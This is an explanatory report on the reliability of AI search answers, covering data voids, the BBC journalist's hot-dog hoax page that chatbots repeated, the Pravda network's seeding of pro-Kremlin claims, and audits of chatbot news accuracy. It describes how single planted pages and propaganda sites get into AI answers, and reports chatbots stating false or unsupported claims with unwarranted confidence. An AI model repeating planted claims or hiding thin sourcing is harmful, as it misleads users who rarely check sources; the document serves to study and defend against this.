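A plausibility check can mistake real news for satire. Suppose 100 of 10,000 retrieved passages are satirical, and a detector catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 28% of the rest, roughly GPT-5 mini's rate on the Romanian sentences. It would flag 2,772 factual passages, so fewer than 3% of the flagged passages would be satire. With a false alarm rate of 1%, about 45% of them would be. Detectors should do better on full articles than on single sentences, but satire is rare enough in most searches that even a good detector will flag a lot of real news. This is likely to be the strangest news, including events after the model's training ended.

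A flag is therefore a better reason to search again than to discard the page. If a US president had died, every major news site would have reported it, so a second search that finds only one obscure article is strong evidence of a hoax. A lack of other coverage means little for a claim about roundabouts in a Welsh town. To check that claim, the system would have to consult Guinness World Records, the authority named in the story. According to Silicon UK, Guinness does list a roundabout record for the Plough Roundabout in Hemel Hempstead, which consists of six small roundabouts inside a large one. A model that judged only by plausibility might well accept Black's invented story and reject the real record as a joke.

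## Answering when few reliable pages exist

A second search helps only if someone reliable has written about the subject. For many questions nobody has, so the system must decide what to do with the one or two pages it finds.

### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". By this definition, a search term can return hundreds of pages and still be a data void if none of them is reliable.

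Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five types of data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) takes examples from their work, some of which appear below.

| Type | Why reliable pages are missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking news | People search before reporters know the facts | False claims about who was behind the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas |
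| New terms | At first, only the people promoting a term write about it | "Crisis actors", a term conspiracy theorists promoted after mass shootings |
| Outdated terms | Serious authors stop using a term, but people still search for it | "Social justice", which opponents increasingly wrote about |
| Fragmented concepts | Different words for one subject lead to different pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" in 2018 |
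| Problematic queries | Few serious authors address a loaded question directly | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

In a data void, a list of links often shows the reader that something is wrong, because it may be an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no newspaper or public body among them. An AI search summary turns those pages into a paragraph that looks much the same whether it draws on one page or a thousand. Readers are also less likely to check the sources. Futurism mentions a study in which people were 58% less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appeared above it.

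The model is also less likely to catch the error. It probably learned little about such a subject in training, so it has little to compare the page with.

### One page about hot dogs

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a page titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that did not exist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

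The test shows that a single page can be enough for an AI system to base an answer on. Neither Google's system nor ChatGPT required a second source, and neither discounted a ranking whose author had put himself at the top.

Gizmodo points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the topic, and Germain's page had no competitors, so his experiment does not prove that one page can overturn an established answer. Germain makes the same distinction in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, where he expects AI to answer well on Plato's main ideas because many sources agree about them. Claude's result is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have rejected the page as unreliable or may not have found it yet.

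At least one attempt to repeat the trick failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that ranked herself first, based on a later contest that Germain recalls as being in Paris. The AI tool she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. By then his page was no longer the only one on the subject, because he had repeated the claim in a BBC article to expose it and several bloggers had covered the story. Germain thinks this is the main reason she failed. He also made up a claim about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping, and no other pages competed with that one. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for it during the recording, AI Overviews presented the officers as real.

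The answers about hot dogs changed after people wrote about the hoax. Gizmodo found that AI Overviews now reported that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. On 23 February, Gemini described Germain's page as satire, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026).

### How often one page is enough

Two larger experiments, both published in October 2026, give a better idea of how typical Germain's result was. Guerra and colleagues found or created 56 data voids and published one page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one in a neutral, an enthusiastic and a sceptical tone. The planted page surfaced in 31% of the 504 answers. How well established the website was mattered far more than the choice of chatbot or the tone of the question, neither of which made a large difference.

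Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search tools, six of them aimed mainly at Chinese users. Eight of the ten cited the team's articles about an invented concept within a week. Only three cited its articles on a widely discussed topic, which fits the idea that existing coverage protects an answer. But only three cited its articles about an invented product, even though the product, like the concept, had no earlier coverage, possibly because a question about what to buy also matches pages about real products.

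In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues put articles on a self-hosted website, and the articles went uncited for a week. Germain's success with a personal site may therefore be less typical than it looks.

The most harmful data voids are probably subjects with plenty of pages, where most of the writers have something to sell. Germain also found AI answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts that came from press releases promoting those businesses. Small brands have a similar problem. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to scam sites in the answers. A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

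### The Pravda network

Governments can also influence answers where coverage is scarce, and researchers disagree about whether Russia has done so on purpose. The dispute concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites with almost no original content. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and put out some 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

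In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. It argued that Pravda aims at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming. As evidence of intent, NewsGuard cited a speech in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

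Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and blamed gaps in coverage. The breakdown below of NewsGuard's results comes from The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, and the number of false claims comes from Techdirt.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
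| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | Based on 15 false claims that the network had spread | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure details in Pravda stories |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.5% | 5% (21 of 416 answers) |
| Other results | 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive | 8% linked to a Pravda site, including 1% that did so to support a false claim |

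The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues put each question to the four chatbots 32 times in all, from Manchester and Bern. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to a Pravda site, but 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions did, as did 20 of the 160 answers about obscure details. A test of only obscure claims will therefore find more Pravda links than one that includes famous ones.

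The two teams may also have counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and of grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The second criticism seems inconsistent with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists debunked claims separately. But NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement.

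NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and results varied widely by chatbot. In the later study, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, compared with 3.8% for Copilot and Grok in Switzerland.

Timing could matter too, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about six weeks after NewsGuard's widely covered report. By then, developers had had time to react, and journalists had written new pages about some of the claims. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that in an informal check in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims in NewsGuard's report as false and linked to fact-checkers. If the coverage caused this, the same thing happened with the Pravda claims as with the hot dog ranking.

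The 5% figure is not precise either. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. Replacing a few of the questions could have changed the result a lot.

### Deliberate seeding or missing coverage?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the chatbots, Pravda links would have appeared on all kinds of topics. Instead, they appeared almost only where mainstream media had written nothing. They add that an operation targeting data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda mass-translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject.

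This is good evidence that missing coverage determines when Pravda's pages get into an answer, but weaker evidence about intent, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without aiming at any of them. Lawfare describes both deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots and false stories that end up in search results after fringe sites have spread them. The two explanations are compatible, since propagandists supply the false pages and the lack of reliable pages lets them into answers.

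The study also provides little evidence about training. "Grooming" can mean planting text in training data, but a link in an answer usually comes from retrieval. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the false answers could be hallucinations, though they consider this unlikely because several chatbots supported the same claims. However, the tests of correlated errors showed that different models often make the same mistakes, which weakens this argument.

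A developer can exclude 150 known sites without settling the dispute. Excluding them would remove the Pravda links but leave the data voids, and the next unreliable site to cover the same subjects would take Pravda's place.

All 13 questions were in English, including those asked from Switzerland, so the results may not apply to languages with little free press. Where a government controls most news outlets, the data void can extend to ordinary political news. A search may return hundreds of articles on an election, all from outlets that one of the candidates controls. Pravda's translations would also compete with far fewer independent reports in such a language than in English.

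### Declining to answer

The simplest way for a chatbot to avoid giving a false answer is to decline to answer, but chatbots have largely stopped doing this. In NewsGuard's regular tests with false news claims, the ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Meanwhile, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard linked the change to web search, which gives chatbots material for an answer on almost any subject.

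Whether a system should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a correct answer does one unit of good, a false one does L units of harm, and a refusal does neither. If p is the probability of being right, answering is worthwhile when p is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

**p > L / (1 + L)**

A wrong answer about hot dogs does little harm, so L might be 0.1, and a 10% chance of being right is enough to justify answering. For a drug dose, L might be 19, and the system should answer only if it is more than 95% sure.

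The same reasoning applies to NewsGuard's figures. If the remaining answers were all correct, the share of correct answers rose by 14 percentage points, from 51% to 65%, while the share of false ones rose by 17. The change was therefore an improvement only if L is below 14/17, or about 0.8. A false answer about the news would have to do less harm than a correct one does good, which seems optimistic. But NewsGuard asked only about false claims, not the ordinary questions that chatbots used to refuse for no good reason, and the change probably helped with those.

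A refusal is more useful if it tells the user what the search did not find. Google's revised hot dog answer did this by stating that it had found no journalists known for the sport. When Gizmodo asked ChatGPT after the hoax, ChatGPT noted that no data was available but still listed hypothetical champions, headed by the journalist Kara Swisher, without any source.

### Answering with a warning

A chatbot can also use a doubtful page and warn the reader about it, but it usually gives no warning. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, only 27% of the 149 answers that used material from the planted page included a warning or expressed doubt. This was most common when the question was already sceptical (41%) and least common when it was neutral (16%).

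Results were worse for shoppers. In Podqi's test, when a risky site came up, the chatbot suggested buying there 57% of the time, mentioned the site neutrally 34% of the time, and advised against it only 9% of the time.

The wording of a warning also matters. Alyukov and colleagues looked at 30 answers that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the false claim. About two thirds included a warning that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The other third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site the same standing as a newspaper.

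Some search engines already show a banner when a query hits a data void, but not consistently. Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing these banners on to the chatbots that use the search results. Developers could also add a fixed rule, such as showing a warning whenever only one source remains after the system removes copies. Trusting and sceptical users would then see the same warnings.

### Searching in other languages

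A data void in one language may not exist in another. A claim about a laboratory in Armenia might have no reliable coverage in English but several careful reports in Armenian.

AI search tools seem to make limited use of this. Liu and colleagues put the same questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to all ten tools. Of the websites that ChatGPT cited, 24% had Chinese titles, compared with 96% for Qwen, a chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Chinese and English tools relied on largely separate sets of sources, so a user who consults only one group misses most of what the other would find.

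The researchers did not test whether searching in more languages makes answers more accurate, and the results would probably be mixed. Pravda publishes the same stories in dozens of languages, so a false claim that turns up in French, German and Polish may still have a single origin. Searching in the local language also works badly where the government controls the press. Reports by exiled journalists or media in neighbouring countries may then be more useful.

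### Naming the single source

When only one page supports a claim, the system can tell the reader so. For example, "Thomas Germain ranks himself first on his own website" would have been an accurate answer to the hot dog question. This approach keeps true facts available when they appear on only one page, as many facts about small places and forgotten people do.

Readers cannot tell from a link alone that a claim rests on a single page. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, the planted page surfaced in 156 answers, and 144 of them linked to it, but most of the answers gave no sign that the claim rested on that page alone.

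Chatbots can already give this information when users press them for it. After further questions from Gizmodo, ChatGPT wrote that the hot dog claims came mainly from "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page. By then, however, it could draw on articles about the hoax. Judging a lone page is harder before anyone else has written about it, but a system can still report how many sources it found and who published them.

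### Filling the gap

All these options leave the data void in place. Someone can also fill it by publishing a reliable page, as fact-checkers do. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how much this helps. From February 2026, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about false claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. In five months they identified 39 major errors. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

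Chatbots often corrected their errors after a fact check was published. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photograph of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, then corrected themselves once the fact check appeared. But two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly claimed that he was not the mayor.

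Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI raised a similar objection and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These are fair points about how often ordinary users would see such errors, but they matter less for the comparison between answers before and after a fact check, since Full Fact used the same channel both times. A chatbot's answers can also change by chance, however.

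Fact-checkers cannot cover every topic in advance. Nobody would have thought to write a page denying that technology journalists compete at eating hot dogs, and during breaking news people start asking questions before even a fast fact check is published.

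## Testing how accurate the answers are

Published error rates for AI answers in 2026 range from about 4% to 90%. Researchers test much the same products, but they ask different questions and count different things as errors, so a rate means little without details of the test.

### Four checks on an answer

A test can check whether an answer is true, whether the cited page supports it, whether that page is reliable, and whether the system challenges a question that rests on a false premise. An answer can pass some of these checks and fail others. The hot dog ranking was false, but the page it came from fully supported it. Google's 2023 answer about abortion cited a reliable newspaper but reversed the article's meaning. A user asked DuckDuckGo when Donald Trump had died of rabies, and it supplied a date instead of challenging the premise. A correct answer can also link to a page that never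 mentions the fact, so the reader cannot use the page to confirm it.

Each check needs different material. To test whether answers are true, researchers need correct answers from outside the system. To test whether the cited pages support an answer, they need only the answer and the pages, and software can compare thousands of these. For the reliability check, someone has to rate the sites, and the premise check needs questions that deliberately assume something false.

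### Chatbots against ordinary search

Few tests compare AI answers with the search results people would otherwise use. An exception is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a joint experiment with NewsGuard published in August 2026.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, with a fact check of each. The researchers wrote two questions per story, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

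In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, and collected the first page of links and any AI search summary. It did not analyse Yandex's summaries because they rarely appeared.

NPR then asked three things about each AI answer:

- Did it open with an accurate yes or no or, if the question was leading, with a challenge to the premise?
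- Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
- Did it reach the correct conclusion?

Three yeses counted as a debunk, three noes as a complete failure, and a mix as muddled. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, and they left a story unchallenged less often than the search results did. AI search summaries also debunked most of the stories, but they failed more often than the links below them. Google's AI Overviews usually debunked the story, Bing's summaries usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing's result rests on at most 14 answers, because it showed a summary for fewer than half the questions.

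The rule for search results was generous because one sound link was enough to pass, even if a reader would have had to pick it out from several that repeated the falsehood. This makes the chatbots' lead over search more convincing and the summaries' shortfall against search less convincing.

Some chatbots did well because they examined the sources. When ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, its answer included a note that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

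Coding rules affect how muddled answers are scored. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer added in its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation could be found. More lenient rules might have counted that as a warning, but many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

Google said its products had performed well, but it disagreed with the method. It argued that many of the "so-called 'failed' responses" gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The second point is fair, because the test cannot show how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. That limitation matters less when comparing the tools, since they were all tested on the same questions.

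Google also said it had updated some of the answers, and the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary. Repeating the test with the same 30 questions would therefore partly measure those changes.

### What 30 questions can show

If a chatbot answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

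With p = 0.75 and n = 30, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. A chatbot that debunked three-quarters of the stories could therefore have a true debunking rate between about 60% and 90% on stories of this kind.

The real margin is wider because the questions came in pairs. A chatbot that finds a good fact check for the neutral question will probably find it for the leading one too. By the formula used earlier for related sources, two questions whose results have a correlation of ρ count as 2 / (1 + ρ) independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, the 30 questions count as 20, and the margin grows to 19 points. If both questions in a pair always had the same result, the 30 would count as only 15, and the margin would be 22 points.

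Averaging the six chatbots' results narrows the margin of error less than 180 independent answers would, because the answers concern the same 15 stories and different models tend to make the same mistakes. With independent answers, the margin would be 6 points.

Two chatbots are easier to compare, because both were tested on the same stories and only the stories on which they differ matter. Suppose one debunks 24 stories and the other 20, and they differ on eight, with the first doing better on six and the second on two. Two equally good chatbots would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time, so even a gap of 13 points could easily be due to chance.

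Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 290 independent questions. Asking the same 30 questions repeatedly would show how much a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, but would add no new stories.

### Two tests of AI Overviews

Two much larger tests of Google's AI Overviews found that most answers were right but that many lacked full support from their sources. For The New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions compiled by OpenAI. AI models judged whether each answer was right and whether the linked passages supported every claim in it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) at Washington University in St. Louis used searches that were trending on Google. An AI model split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages.

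| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When | October 2025 and February 2026 | March and April 2026 |
| Searches | 4,326 difficult factual questions | 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview |
| Correct answers | 85%, then 91% | Not tested |
| Evidence for each claim | The passages Google linked to | The full text of the cited pages |
| Claims with support | 67% | 89% |
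| Overviews with support for every claim | 39%, counting only correct ones | 42% |

Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Readers of the newer version were therefore less likely to be able to confirm a correct answer from the links.

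Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that its questions don't resemble what people search for, and that one AI was grading another. Wrong reference answers matter more as scores rise. If 3% of them were wrong, a perfect system would score 97%, and a third of the errors measured for a system scoring 91% could come from the test itself. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's corrected version of the set are within about three points of their scores on the original. Oumi also checked a sample of the AI judgements by hand, though it mentions only 25 overviews for the check on whether sources supported the answers.

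Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that each SimpleQA question had to make an older OpenAI model hallucinate before it could enter the set. Everyday questions are probably easier. But every SimpleQA question has one undisputed answer that does not change, which avoids some of the difficulties of answering questions about news.

In the Washington University study, about one claim in nine lacked support. Most of these did not appear on any cited page, such as a statement that Coachella tickets were on sale through AXS. Such claims may still be true. The cited pages contradicted only 2.7% of all claims. For example, one overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

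The true share of unsupported claims may be well below 11%. The researchers could not read cited pages on social media, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the software read them. Oumi's figure is probably higher because Oumi asked harder questions and used short passages instead of whole pages.

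Xu and colleagues also rated the cited sites, using credibility scores that combine expert and public ratings. The sites averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the first page of ordinary search results. Social media and similar sites supplied 14% of the cited links but 41% of the links in ordinary results. The quality of the sources had almost no correlation with how well they supported the claims. Giving a system a list of trusted sites may therefore improve its sources without making its answers more faithful to them.

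### News and election questions

In February 2025, the Tow Center at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The researchers chose extracts for which a Google search returned the article in its first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than three-quarters of Grok 3's links led to error pages. The test measured citation, so it is only weak evidence of whether the tools could answer questions about the events in the articles.

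Later that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC, reports a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. In one answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it used a satirical radio segment as a source.

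The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Each question also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which gave the assistant another way to fail. Encouragingly, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's own assessments still fell from 51% in its first study to 37%. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no newer round seems to have appeared.

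Chatbots did far better on questions with a single checkable answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC stories in six languages, usually within a day of publication. Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, and three others exceeded 90%. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. More than 70% of errors occurred because the search missed the relevant facts or found a page with different details, such as an English article with another figure.

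The same study then put false premises into some questions. One asked what share of the Project 2025 policy plan the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", when the figure of 53% came from a different organisation. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The scoring was strict, since an answer of 53% counted as wrong even though only the attribution was false. Noticing a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false premises but answered 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 noticed 59% and answered 70% correctly, because its searches often turned up the real facts.

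The 90% error rate comes from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026. Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges modelled on panels of experts, put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. An answer about the US midterm elections failed if it contained a factual error, leaned towards one party or used a poor source, such as a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Across all topics, almost a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality. If that rate also held for elections, factual errors and bias together could account for failures in at most about 60% of the election answers, and poor sources would have to explain the remaining failures.

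Across all topics combined, 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual error, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best sources of the four, which is further evidence that good sources do not guarantee accurate answers.

Forum AI's judges agreed with its experts 86% of the time, so the judges' mistakes could distort the measured error rates, especially low ones. The correction for AI detectors also applies here. If the judges caught 86% of the answers with errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the accurate ones, the true error rate would be about 5% for ChatGPT and about 47% for Grok.

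A September audit by NewsGuard, which sells reliability labels for news sites, looked only at sources. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers about the elections, and 48.2% of them cited at least one partisan site that imitates a local newspaper, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that answers to everyday questions about how to vote are becoming more accurate, but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still give incomplete and inconsistent answers.

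No published audit of this kind appears to cover models released since September 2026, so the rates above may be too high for the newest systems. However, the Oumi test shows that accuracy and support do not always improve together.

### Why the rates differ so much

The day before the midterms, news outlets across the political spectrum reported that chatbots were misinforming voters. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of this coverage, points out that the error rates in the reports came from different studies, which asked different questions in different months. Several of the tests changed one condition at a time or reported their results in more than one way, which shows how much such choices affect the error rate.

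| Choice | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- |
| Subject of the question | In the EBU study, 9% of answers about the number of World Cup host countries had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% about whether Trump was starting a trade war |
| False premise | GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 19% in the test by Suzgun and colleagues |
| Answer format | Average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when chatbots had to answer without a list of options |
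| Web search | Turning it off lowered accuracy on US and Canadian news by 31 to 46 points |
| Refusals | NewsGuard's June 2025 failure rate was 40% with refusals and 28% without |
| Unit | In the study by Xu and colleagues, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim |
| Number of criteria | Forum AI's failure rate for election answers was 36% for factual errors and 90% for any problem |

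Results also depend on the version of the product. In the Tow Center's test, the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free ones, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. Counting only correct answers or only wrong ones would therefore change which version looked better.

NewsGuard's practice of counting refusals together with false answers has a similar effect. In its June 2025 audit, 94 of 330 responses contained false information and 38 gave no answer. Adding the two makes sense if the aim is to have every falsehood debunked, but if the concern is errors spreading to new web pages, refusals are harmless and should be counted separately.

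### Designing a test for one system

A developer or an organisation that relies on a search tool can avoid most of these problems by settling the details in advance.

1. Draw one set of questions at random from what users really ask, and write a second set to probe known weaknesses, such as false premises, satire and data voids. The first shows how often users meet errors and the second shows where they come from. Averaging the two would answer neither question.
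2. Write the correct answers and the coding rules before seeing any output. Record refusals, warnings and muddled answers separately.
3. Use the product as users have it, with the same web access and subscription level, and note the date and version. TechSpot mentions that Google can show different overviews for the same search seconds apart, so each question needs several attempts.
4. Put the same questions to ordinary search and to the previous version of the system.
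5. Have two people code a sample without knowing which system wrote each answer. If an AI judge codes the rest, measure how often it misses errors and how often it invents them.
6. Keep some of the questions secret, so that a later test measures the system and not repairs to particular answers.

It also helps to find out which step failed. The developer has to improve the search if the results lacked the right page, but a better search will not help if the model misread it. One experiment suggests how much the evidence matters. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best score for judging claims was 0.90 when researchers gave models summaries of relevant PolitiFact fact checks, compared with 0.27 without them. The 0.90 is close to a best case, because the fact checks already contained the verdicts.

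### From an error rate to errors a day

Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. In *Google AI Overviews*, Chandler (2026) assumes that half of these searches show an AI Overview and that 9% of the overviews are wrong, which gives about 616 million wrong answers a day.

Both assumptions are doubtful. In the study by Xu and colleagues, only 13.7% of searches produced an overview, but the sample was full of short searches about sport. For searches phrased as questions, the share was 64.7%. The 9% comes from questions selected to be difficult, so the table also includes a hypothetical rate of 3% to show the effect if everyday questions were easier.

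| Searches with an AI Overview | 3% of overviews wrong | 9% of overviews wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13.7% | 56 million a day | 169 million a day |
| 50% | 205 million a day | 616 million a day |

The lowest figure for daily errors is very large, but the highest is 11 times as large, so headlines that give a specific number deserve little weight. In these totals, a wrong film date also counts as much as a wrong drug dose. None of these tests measured how many wrong answers people go on to publish, which is how errors return to the web.

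### How often people check

Most users don't seem to open the sources. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, since people also click to read more, and some may check an answer elsewhere.

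Trust is one likely reason. In BBC research published alongside the EBU study, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

The wording of an answer also strongly affects whether people check it. Ortiz describes an experiment by Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, in which people saw a trivia question and only the opening words of an AI's reply. Nearly 90% of people relied on the answer when those words expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look it up themselves when the words expressed doubt. People may therefore be quite willing to check when an answer expresses doubt. In the Tow Center's test, however, ChatGPT identified 134 of 200 articles incorrectly and signalled doubt only 15 times.

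Opening the link does not always show whether an answer is correct, since more than half of the correct AI Overviews in Oumi's later test were not fully supported by the pages they linked to. Caulfield recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them, which he says usually produces a better answer. This probably works best when the first search found good pages that the model used badly. It is less likely to help if the error comes from training, because models that had learned a false claim seldom gave it up when researchers asked them to reconsider.

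## Tracing an error and removing it

To fix a false answer, someone needs to know whether it came from training or retrieval, because each needs a different correction.

### A procedure for one false answer

1. Save the exact question, the answer, its links, the model version and the date. Ask again in several new conversations, because the chatbot may give the false answer only some of the time.
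2. Ask with web search switched off, then with it on. If the app has no switch, a developer can often reach the same model without search through its programming interface.
3. Find the earliest page that makes the claim. It helps to search for the strangest detail, such as a misspelt name, because copies tend to keep it. Web archives can show when a page first contained the claim.
4. List the later pages and work out where each author got the claim.
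5. Ask the people who run the first page and its copies to correct them, and report the answer to the developer.
6. Ask the original question again, many times and on different days.

The second step narrows down where the error is.

| Search off | Search on | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | True | The error is in the model, and the retrieved pages override it |
| True | False | A retrieved page is false, or the model misread it |
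| False | False | The error is in the model, the pages or both; giving the model a reliable page may show which |
| True | True | The error comes and goes, or depends on the wording of the question |

A false answer given with search off can also be a new hallucination that no page contained. A learned error usually returns in the same form, while a hallucination often changes between attempts. This is only a clue, since a model can hallucinate the same thing repeatedly.

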